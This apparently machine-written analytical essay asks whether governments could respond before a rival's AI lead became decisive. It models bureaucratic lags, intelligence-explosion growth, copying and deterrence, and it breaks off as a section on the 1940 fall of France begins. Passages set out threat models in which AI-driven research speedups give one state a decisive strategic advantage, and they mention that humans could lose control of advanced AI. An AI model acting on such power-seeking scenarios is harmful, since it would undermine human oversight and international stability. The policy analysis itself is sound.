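# Could states respond in time if one country's AI lead grew within months?

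## Why states take time to answer a rival's gain in power

Some forecasters think one country's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) could grow within months once AI systems do the research that improves AI. A rival government that needs a parliament, a budget and a coalition to act might not respond in time. Governments have usually taken years to answer a rival's rise, because they have to notice it, agree on what to do, find the money and then build what they need. Much of that delay comes from how legislatures vote, how ministries plan and how long a production line takes to set up, which are not specific to AI.

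### Balancing and underbalancing

A power shift is a change in the relative ability of states to coerce or resist one another. A country can keep all its soldiers and factories and still lose power if a rival gains faster. States usually respond by countering the stronger or more threatening state, which political scientists call balancing. A government can build up its own strength, for example by rearming (internal balancing), join with others, for example through a defence pact (external balancing), or do both at once.

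Realists, who explain international relations mainly through states' pursuit of power and survival, expect balancing to happen more or less automatically. No authority stands above states to protect them, so a state that wants to stay independent has to worry about any neighbour strong enough to coerce it, even one that is friendly today. The obvious precaution is to arm or find allies. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz argued that as states react to each other in this way, power among them tends back towards a balance.

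In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (2004) uses the term underbalancing for cases where states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react to it, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". Schweller thinks inadequate responses are the most common of these failures and failure to recognise the threat the least common. In a later book of the same title, Schweller examines Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the South American war of the 1860s between Paraguay and its neighbours, and concludes that divided states with politically constrained leaders are the most likely to underbalance. R. McKay Stangler, in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose once everyone knows who the aggressor was. This is a serious objection, and Schweller partly concedes it. A government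 that moved slowly may have been negligent or reasonably unsure. Dating each step of its response does not settle which, but it does show where the delays occurred.

### Three lags and a window

Economists have divided this kind of delay into stages, because governments also face it when they try to fight recessions. Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, separated the time before anyone recognises the need for action, the time between recognition and action, and the time before the action has effects. Textbooks now often use only two stages. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, a chapter for economics students, defines the inside lag as the time from a shock to the policy response, and the outside lag as the time from the policy to its effect on the economy.

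The same scheme applies to a power shift. The recognition lag runs from the start of the shift until the government accepts that it is happening and matters. An analyst's warning does not end this lag unless ministers believe it. The decision lag runs from that acceptance until the government has authorised and funded a response. Together, these two lags make up the inside lag. The implementation lag, the counterpart of the outside lag, runs from authorisation until the response has a real effect. OpenStax's *Practical problems with discretionary fiscal policy*, another teaching text, instead defines the implementation lag as ending when projects start. That is too early for defence, because an air-defence battery provides no protection until it is operating, even if the contract has been signed.

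Friedman suspected that the measures governments can take fastest tend to be the ones that work slowest. A central bank can change interest rates in less than a day, but economists think investment responds only after about six months, according to the Macmillan chapter. Public purchases take the longest to arrange but then put people to work almost at once. Building up national strength, however, is slow both to arrange and to take effect. In a recession, the spending itself is much of the remedy, but a state responding to a rival's gain in power needs the finished weapon, power station or data centre, and spending only starts the work of building it.

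What matters is how the three lags compare with the response window, the time from the start of a power shift until a response can no longer restore the balance. A response can succeed only if:

recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag < response window

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because a response can arrive in time and still be too small. Missing it guarantees failure.

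In a hypothetical case, a government needs 6 months to accept that a rival is pulling ahead, 9 months to pass and fund a programme, and 24 months to get it working, or 39 months in total. If the government has 60 months to respond, the programme is ready with 21 months to spare, enough to recover from a false start. If it has 12 months, time runs out while the bill is still being debated, three months before the money comes through.

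Speeding up any one stage would not let the government respond within 12 months. Instant recognition would cut the total to 33 months, and an instant vote would cut it to 30. Even equipment that worked on the day of the vote would come too late, because recognition and decision alone take 15 months. The government would have to recognise the shift and decide faster, and also choose a response that takes less time to carry out. Taking 2 months to recognise the shift, 3 to decide and 6 to carry out the decision would bring the total to 11 months.

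This sum simplifies real cases. Stages can overlap, as when a ministry orders components before the final vote. A government may also be able to lengthen the window by slowing its rival. Nobody knows at the time how long the window is, so ministers have to act on a guess about the most important number in the inequality.

The recognition lag can be negative if a government acts on a forecast before the shift begins. Friedman accepted this in principle but advised against relying on it because economic forecasters had a poor record. In the example, a government facing the 12-month window would have to start its budget debate at least 21 months before the rival began to pull away. Few legislatures would approve large sums to counter a danger that had not yet begun, and many of the dangers they did prepare for would never occur.

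### Veto players and the budget year

How long a state takes to decide depends a good deal on how many actors must agree. In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) uses that term for any person, party or institution that must agree before policy can change. Some are created by a constitution, like the American president, House and Senate. Others are parties that a governing coalition needs. By Tsebelis's count, Britain has one veto player, while the United States and Italy have several. When there are more veto players, or their preferences are further apart, there are fewer changes that they all prefer to the existing policy, and large changes become impossible.

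Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no further obstacle. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority therefore adds none, while one from the opposing camp does. Voting rules also affect the number of veto players. When the European Community's governments decided by unanimity, each had a veto. After the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in the late 1980s, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

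This theory concerns how far policy can move, not how many months the move takes. It is reasonable to infer that more veto players also slow the move, since bargaining among more parties takes longer. The Macmillan chapter likewise puts the inside lag on taxes and spending lower in Britain than in the United States. But *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper on political institutions, says the prevailing view takes for granted a trade-off in which more veto players make commitments firmer but adaptation slower.

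Tsebelis's own model also gives a reason to expect exceptions. It represents each player's ideal policy and the existing policy as points on a plane, and a player will accept any policy closer to the ideal than the existing one is. The worse the existing policy looks to a player, the more alternatives that player will accept. A shock that makes the status quo intolerable to every player at once can therefore make large changes possible even in a system with many vetoes. If Congress is alarmed enough, it may act faster than a parliament that sees little need for change, despite the vetoes in its way.

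Even after officials agree on a response, they need time to budget for it. The Pentagon, for example, draws up the American defence budget through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the department spends the money.

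The US defence budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, illustrates the delay. The president's request was due in Congress at the start of February 2026, and the Pentagon normally sends its figures to the White House budget office the December before. The armed services and defence agencies spend at least a year before their own submissions preparing five-year plans, using even older strategy documents. An official who spotted a new threat in March 2026 had already missed the ordinary route into the 2027 request and would have to wait at least nineteen months, until October 2027, for the following year's money.

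Congress set up a bipartisan inquiry into the US defense budget system. After more than 400 interviews, the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) reported that a lack of agility was among the complaints it heard most consistently. Its executive director, Lara Sayer (2024), explained in *Defense Resourcing for the Future* that to start something new in fiscal 2025, the Defense Department needed to have had the idea in 2023 or earlier. Shifting money that Congress has already approved for another purpose, known as "reprogramming", is faster. Sayer's slides list it as taking about three months or longer, compared with two years or more for a new request through the budget cycle. Congress can also vote emergency funds outside the annual cycle, so two years is routine in peacetime but not a fixed minimum.

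Congress often misses its own deadline, too. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps money flowing but generally forbids the department to start new programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes fiscal 2025 as the first year that the American military operated entirely under one. Fiscal 2027 also opened with a stopgap, which froze spending levels through 11 December, as Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*. By mid-September, Williams (2026) had reported in *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* that programmes due to start that fiscal year were on hold until December. Unwillingness to spend was hardly the cause, since the Senate committee was recommending about $1.07 trillion.

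The Pentagon is trying to speed this up. The Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page calls faster and more flexible budgeting a strategic imperative. In the American Enterprise Institute study *Durable Defense* (2026), Mackenzie Eaglen doubts that the current reforms will last without structural changes and sustained support.

### What delay is good for

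Some of this time is useful, and the commission that criticised the budget process also defended parts of it. The months of review let officials compare several courses of action, test them against costs in later years and hear from people whom the decision will affect. They also produce the documents that Congress needs for oversight. Review presumably stops some bad programmes, but nobody can easily count them, while critics can readily point to a good programme that arrived late.

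Waiting also gives a state time to learn about its rival. Despite the criticism of slow governments, Schweller warns that states can also overreact. A state that mistakes a rival with limited aims for one bent on overturning the whole order may, by arming against it, create the enemy it feared. Economists have a milder version of this worry. The Macmillan chapter compares policy to steering a large ship, which turns long after the pilot moves the rudder, so a novice oversteers, then overcorrects, and swings wider each time. Friedman thought that long and variable lags could make even well-meant measures destabilising.

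Governments also need public consent to rearm, because rearmament takes taxpayers' money and sometimes means conscripting their children. A government that skips the debate beforehand may lose support when taxpayers have to pay. Tsebelis traces the case for vetoes back to Montesquieu, who saw liberty in two chambers that could each block the other, and to James Madison, who thought that the more the chambers differed, the harder it would be for a sinister faction to capture both. Tsebelis takes no position on whether faster government is better, and sees no consensus. Whether people want a system that can change the status quo quickly or one that cannot depends on whether they like the status quo.

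Some of these benefits take longer to obtain than others. A legislature can give or withhold consent in a few days if it has to, but a government cannot control how quickly evidence about a rival's intentions arrives. Waiting also matters more when the window for a response is short. In the invented example, spending three months checking whether the threat is real makes no difference if the window is 60 months, but uses up a quarter of a 12-month window. The case for checking first is strongest when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with an attack, and weaker for a measure that the government could cancel the following year.

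Governments can also do some of the deliberation in advance. Unemployment insurance pays out more in a recession without a new vote because legislators argued about the rules years earlier. Economists call such arrangements automatic stabilisers, and they have almost no inside lag, the delay between a shock and the government's response. It is less clear whether a government could write a comparable rule for a rival's gain in power, because statisticians don't measure power every month as they do unemployment.

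### The choice of cases

The measurements come from seven episodes, from the fall of France in 1940 to the American cut-off in June 2026 of foreign access to frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Each has a date to count from and public records of orders, votes and budgets. The episodes cover decisions made in war and in peace, by single governments and by the 27 members of the European Union trying to act together.

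These cases are not a random sample. Episodes with a clear starting date tend to be sudden and public, which makes them easier to recognise than a shift that builds up inside a few companies' laboratories. The recognition lags here are therefore probably shorter than usual. The sample also leaves out rises in power that no state answered, because there is no response to put a date on.

Unlike the other cases, the COVID-19 pandemic involved no rival state. A virus does not hide its intentions or bargain, and governments cannot balance against it in the realist sense. But infections multiplied within days and weeks, so officials had to act while case numbers were still small but about to become large. The comparison is therefore useful for judging how fast governments recognise a danger and decide what to do about it, though it reveals little about how they treat a competitor.

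## How quickly an AI lead could grow

How long other states would have to respond depends on how fast the leading country could pull ahead. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the American company OpenAI, made the best-known case that they would have very little time. Aschenbrenner wrote that it was "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, the burst of AI progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

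*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes that line as an example of the dominance doctrine, the view that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Supporters of a second view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over many human tasks without upsetting the balance between states. A third group expects humans to lose control of advanced AI, in which case no country would win. The argument for dominance assumes the leader stays in control of its own systems.

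### From automated research to a decisive advantage

An AI lead could grow quickly if AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments, because better AI would then do better research, which would produce better AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the research work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, while the world's human research effort grows by about 4%. The AI figure is so high because each year developers make models about 10 times more efficient to run and install about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. While AI contributes little to research, its fast growth barely affects the total. Once it contributes as much as humans do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological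 progress would then probably fit into less than ten years.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas run out. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way of modelling it:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Suppose A measures how efficiently AI systems turn computing power into research work, and that A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. If r equals 1, A grows by the same percentage every month. If r is below 1, that percentage falls over time, and if r is above 1, it rises. Economists' models of research give r = 1 + λ − β when computing power is fixed. λ is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and β is higher when each new idea takes more work to find than the last. The percentage growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is larger than β.

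Ord points out that this equation ignores the generation time, which is how long each trip around the loop takes. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but finding a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing machines with a new kind could take decades. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, progress cannot race off to infinity the way it does in some simpler models, though it could still be very fast. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the loop was running at machine speed, continue at that higher growth rate for a while, and then level off near some ceiling.

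The leading country would automate research first, so its progress would speed up first. Ord warns that this would widen its lead over a rival a few months behind. The speedup would not change the balance between countries if they all automated research at the same time.

The last step is turning better AI into power over other states. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who believe AI could bring dominance expect new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, large drone swarms, and automated factories that could outproduce any rival. Together these might give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

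Governments would have to respond to all this at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the past century running ten times faster, with people thinking and arguing no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

### A six-month lead in numbers

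A simple model shows how a short lead could become a long one. It counts progress in ordinary months, where one ordinary month is as much progress as the field made in a month before AI sped up research. Country A automates its AI research six months before country B. Until a country automates, it advances by one ordinary month per month. After that it advances m times as fast. So:

A's lead when B automates = 6 × m

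If m is 10, A makes 60 months of ordinary progress in the six months before B reaches the point at which A sped up, so A's six-month lead becomes a five-year lead.

B then speeds up as well. If both countries advance at ten times the ordinary rate, the gap stays at 60 months of ordinary progress, and B reaches A's current position six calendar months later. In calendar time, A is never more than six months ahead, but B should worry about what A could do in those six months with systems five years ahead at the ordinary rate of progress. The gap continues to grow only if faster research keeps speeding up research further.

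| Assumption | A's lead when B speeds up (ordinary months) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at 2 times the ordinary rate | 12 | Stays at 12 |
| Progress at 3 times the ordinary rate | 18 | Stays at 18 |
| Progress at 10 times the ordinary rate | 60 | Stays at 60 |
| Progress starts at 2 times and doubles every 2 months | 28 | Reaches 224 six months later |
| 10 times, with a ceiling 24 ordinary months past automation | 24 | Gone after 2.4 months |
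| 10 times, and B copies A's systems after 3 months | 30 | Stays at 30 |
| 10 times, and B copies A's systems after 1 month | 10 | Stays at 10 |

With the low ceiling, A reaches the limit 2.4 months after automating and has to wait while B catches up. A much higher ceiling would make no difference until A got near it. Copying limits the lead to the speed-up multiplied by the copying delay, so with a tenfold speed-up, even a three-month delay allows a lead of up to 30 months. Copying after a delay of more than six months would not help B, because B would have automated its own research by then. The copying rows assume that B has enough computing power to use what it copies.

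Nobody knows how many months of progress at the ordinary pace would make a lead decisive. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition routed an Iraqi army whose technology was perhaps two or three decades behind. A lead of 60 months, or five years, is well short of that, but if the speed-up kept doubling, the lead would reach almost 19 years within a year of automation. The comparison is loose, because five years of progress in AI could produce more or less than five years of progress in weapons.

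### Forecasts and measurements in late 2026

The best public evidence on the real value of m comes from one American company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

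The main published measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the company's speed-up look larger than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If m is 2, a six-month lead grows to twelve months, which is worrying but far less than 60.

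The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume in both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

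METR's report was the forecast's biggest source, so the forecast and METR's measurement are not independent evidence. The forecast's methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several of the methods simply extend a recent trend.

Others have expected a longer wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of the time remaining have fallen quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade. More than half of those surveyed also thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster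 within five years. The speed-up could therefore be large even if it starts late.

### Computing power and experiments

Sceptics point out that AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. Ten times as many good ideas would be of limited use to a company that couldn't run more experiments.

METR's finding can be used to estimate how strong this brake is. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. That progress comes from both computing power and software. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, software would have had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in improving software,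 so labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty in METR's figures, that comes to about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Fast research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Researchers may already be working about ten times faster, but this has only doubled the pace of progress (m in the table). The same arithmetic suggests that raising m to 10 would require software to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast and labour to speed up 200 to 360 times, even before ideas became harder to find. A lead that grows tenfold is therefore much further off than reports of tenfold productivity might suggest.

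Computing power is unlikely to make up the difference, because its growth would have to speed up too. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. They thought the largest runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before limits on electricity and other inputs forced growth to slow, probably well within a decade.

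According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in dominance reply that AI itself could ease the shortage by speeding up the design and production of better chips. But Ord points to practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially if it needs a new manufacturing method. Better chips would therefore probably arrive too late to matter in a race decided within months.

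Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of that conclusion.

### Espionage and imitation

A rival does not have to repeat the leader's research if it can steal the results or work them out from published models. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Some analysts conclude that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

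Trailing AI companies have so far done well by imitating the leaders. Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles, according to a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote. But in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to let anyone download it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best public models from OpenAI and Google at the time, which both scored 53.

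But the comparison covers only public models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. If a company stops releasing its best models, imitators cannot study them. They could still be stolen, but the thief would need enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies. And if progress were ten times faster, a rival that needed three months to steal and install each new model would always be behind by 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Copying is the best reason to expect that a lead would stay limited while progress is about twice as fast as usual, but it would limit the lead less as the leader sped up.

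### Adoption by armies and firms

Better AI adds to a country's power only once people put it to use. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that organisations still have to buy, produce and learn to work with even the best new ideas, which limits how fast an economy can speed up. AI may also improve unevenly. Ord notes that much recent progress relied on training with tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Progress on checkable tasks might therefore add less to a country's power than one would expect from test scores, because a program can't check the answers to tasks such as planning a military campaign.

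Armies adopt new technology slowly, even compared with other large organisations. Even an excellent drone design has to go through testing, procurement, production and training before it can help win a battle. The Pentagon usually starts its budget cycle more than two years before it spends the money, and it would have to buy the new weapons through much the same offices as the old ones. It also does not own the most capable AI models. A country could therefore be years ahead in AI but only slightly ahead in usable military strength.

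A lead that depends on factories, vehicles or trained soldiers would probably take years longer to build than a lead in cyberspace. An AI system that finds and exploits flaws in other countries' networks can run in existing data centres, so a government with access to it could use it within weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect research to speed up very unevenly, with fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation and slower progress wherever researchers need expensive physical experiments.

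If the leading country's military is slow to adopt AI, a rival has more time to notice the lead and decide how to respond. But the rival's army also has to buy and test systems and train soldiers to use them, and it starts later. Its own slow procurement therefore takes up part of the extra time.

### Nuclear deterrents

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large AI lead might not let one state dictate to another that can destroy its cities. Rendall and colleagues contrast his argument with the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them.

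The argument is that an attacker would need near certainty, not just a good chance, of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power, because a few surviving warheads could kill millions. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to perform as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. Meanwhile, the defender can add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find new ways of delivering its bombs. Each of these measures takes much less effort than defeating it would.

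Fearon has a much stronger case than Aschenbrenner, at least for the next few years, on whether a lead in superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Aschenbrenner thought it would be, because of better sensors, better targeting and missile interceptors made in huge numbers by robot factories. But a country could hardly build physical systems on that enormous scale in the first months of a lead, and its leader would have to be willing to stake the country's survival on an untested plan.

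A nuclear deterrent makes invasion or nuclear attack too dangerous, but it does little against cyberattacks, economic pressure or a slow loss of influence, because no government would start a nuclear war over a trade dispute. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest depend on allies or on other states' restraint. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail, because a government that doubts its deterrent may fire early in a crisis.

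### Why rivals may not see the lead

All these estimates use information that most governments do not have. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but AI capability is harder to measure, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what the models inside it can do. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about which of them is stronger.

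The most capable models also run inside companies for some time before public release. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably argue that the general rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz also quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones and can run them with far more computing power than outside users can. If companies kept their best models in-house for longer, a rival could lose its most useful public sign of how far behind it was.

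Companies' public accounts of their own progress can be incomplete. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

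Outside inspection helped only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Understandably, the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. But as a result, a foreign government could read the headline in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on the day METR published, yet could not check most of that evidence. The faster pace began in October 2025 and METR published in November 2026, so a government that relied on public sources waited about thirteen months for an outside assessment based on the company's internal data. An intelligence service might have done better, but it would still have had to persuade ministers with evidence it could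 not publish.

Better access would not have settled what the evidence meant. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Well-informed forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but by their reading of METR's report, AI was speeding it up by that much.

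A minister who asked these forecasters for advice in August and again in November would have received a much more alarming answer the second time. Some ministers would act on the new answer, and others would wait to see whether it changed again. Uncertainty can also cause a government to imagine a lead that does not exist and, in the worst case, to attack because of it.

### From months to many years

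In the shortest plausible case, states would have months to respond. If the balance of power begins to shift only when the leader automates its research, a rival six months behind might have between six months and a year. Time would run out that quickly only if progress kept accelerating, rivals failed to catch up by copying the leader, and the leader found a fast way to coerce others, most likely through cyberattacks. All of this is possible, but nobody has yet measured an overall speed-up much above a factor of two.

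The window is somewhat longer if counted from October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up. Lifland and colleagues consider it about as likely as not that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive by the end of 2027. If it arrives then and immediately gives the leader a decisive advantage, the window is 26 months long, and half of it had passed by early December 2026.

Rivals could have several years to respond if they copy the leader's AI, if AI capabilities reach a low ceiling, or if militaries adopt AI slowly. Any one of these could be enough. If AI doesn't outperform people at nearly all tasks until 2047, the date in the 2023 survey, rivals have about two decades. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent may always be able to prevent its own conquest, even if it loses much of its influence over everything else.

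The hypothetical government that needed 39 months to recognise a threat, fund a response and build it would finish 13 months after the 26-month window closed, or about 18 years early if it had until 2047.

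## The fall of France in 1940 and the American response

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice 43 days later. Many governments had counted on the French army to hold Germany back, as it had in the First World War. Its defeat left Germany in control of most of western Europe, with only Britain and its empire still fighting. French generals had days to respond to the attack, while the United States, neutral and an ocean away, had 19 months before it entered the war.

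### From the Meuse to the armistice

The Allies expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium, and on 10 May they sent their best troops there. The strongest German force was farther south, squeezing more than 41,000 vehicles along four roads through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French high command thought almost impassable to tanks. French pilots reported armoured columns there on the first night. Headquarters took them for a secondary attack, and on the morning of 13 May French intelligence still thought the main attack was in Belgium. That afternoon German infantry began crossing the river Meuse at Sedan.

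The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, ordered reserves to the Meuse on 11 May. They travelled by rail only at night, for fear of air attack. Nobody felt much urgency, because French officers assumed that the Germans would spend days bringing up artillery before trying to cross. The Germans used bombers instead. A German armoured division could have dive-bombers overhead 45 to 75 minutes after asking for them. French orders took 48 hours to reach the field from headquarters and take effect, according to America's *Strange Victory*, a review of the historian Ernest May's book of that name.

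On 15 May the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, telephoned Winston Churchill to say that France had lost the battle. On 19 May Reynaud dismissed Gamelin, who had just proposed cutting off the German tanks by attacking their long flanks from north and south. The new commander, Maxime Weygand, had come from Syria and wanted to see the front before he decided anything, which caused a delay of about two days. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and trapped the northern armies.

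The French therefore had at most ten days to restore the front. They needed about four days to accept where the main attack was, and changing commanders and issuing a single round of orders could take another four.

In June the argument moved to the cabinet. Reynaud wanted the army to surrender in the field while the government carried on the war from North Africa with the navy and the empire. Weygand refused because the army would have taken the blame. He and Marshal Philippe Pétain, the deputy prime minister, wanted the government to ask for an armistice. On 16 June the British cabinet approved an offer to merge Britain and France in one afternoon, and French ministers dismissed it that evening. Reynaud resigned, Pétain replaced him and asked Germany for terms within hours, and France and Germany signed an armistice on 22 June.

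### Slow reactions or weak forces

May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that France lost because its leaders were too slow to recognise the attack and react to it, not because they lacked the means to stop it. France had 3,254 tanks on the north-eastern front against 2,439 German ones, and the Allies had about 45% more artillery than Germany. Germany was stronger in the air, especially in bombers, but May thinks its decisive advantage was a plan built around its opponents' habits.

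The Germans tested this plan in war games. Ulrich Liss, an intelligence officer who had studied French and British methods for years, played the Allied side and reacted as slowly as he expected the real commanders to. The attack through the Ardennes succeeded in the games, which helped persuade a sceptical general staff to try it. The Allies had better spies but no comparable routine for using what they learned. When a report arrived from Switzerland that the Germans would come through the Ardennes, Allied intelligence officers marked it as a German hoax.

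Other historians broadly agree that the French command was slow. Times Higher Education's *Overrun but not entirely overruled* (2003) summarises Julian Jackson's *The Fall of France* as an account of missed opportunities, delayed orders and a dithering high command. Jackson thinks the politics of the 1930s help explain the consequences of the defeat more than its causes. Fishman (2020), reviewing Richard Carswell's survey of the literature, reports that most historians now explain the defeat by chance events and decisions made during the battle. Few still blame a decadent society, though much of the public does.

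May's critics mostly think he underrates the German army. Jackson and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2006) both argue that he exaggerates its insecurity. R. L. DiNardo, in StrategyPage's *Book Review* of May's work, objects that he overlooks how much better the Germans organised their divisions. DiNardo also points out that May contradicts himself by advising policymakers to discount country specialists, when the German war games were useful precisely because Liss was one.

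Douglas Porch gives a harsher verdict in *Defeat and Division* (2022), which Nash quotes in *Book Review*. Porch considers French forces so inept, badly equipped and indifferently led that even placing them differently would probably not have saved the Allies. If so, the Allies would probably have lost even if a faster high command had moved those troops to the right place in time.

May's and Porch's explanations differ less than they seem to, because France was slow partly because of its equipment. Between 1923 and 1939 it spent only 0.15% of its military budget on radio and other communications, and most of its tanks had no radio. Its staff training rewarded careful calculation, and an officer who acted without orders risked a charge of insubordination. Nobody could have fixed all these problems in a week in May 1940. A government that wants to react within days has to buy the equipment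 and train the people years earlier.

The reviewer in America makes a different complaint, that May ends his story too early and leaves out the struggle over the armistice. The complaint is fair, because by mid-June the army had lost mainland France, but the government still had a navy, an empire and a choice about whether to fight on. It gave up because those who wanted an armistice prevailed over the prime minister, and faster orders in May would not have settled that argument.

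France's allies and friends had prepared no better. According to Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* of Philip Nord's *France 1940*, Nord believes that other states, including the United States, had relied on the French to do most of the work of resisting Germany.

### Washington in the summer of 1940

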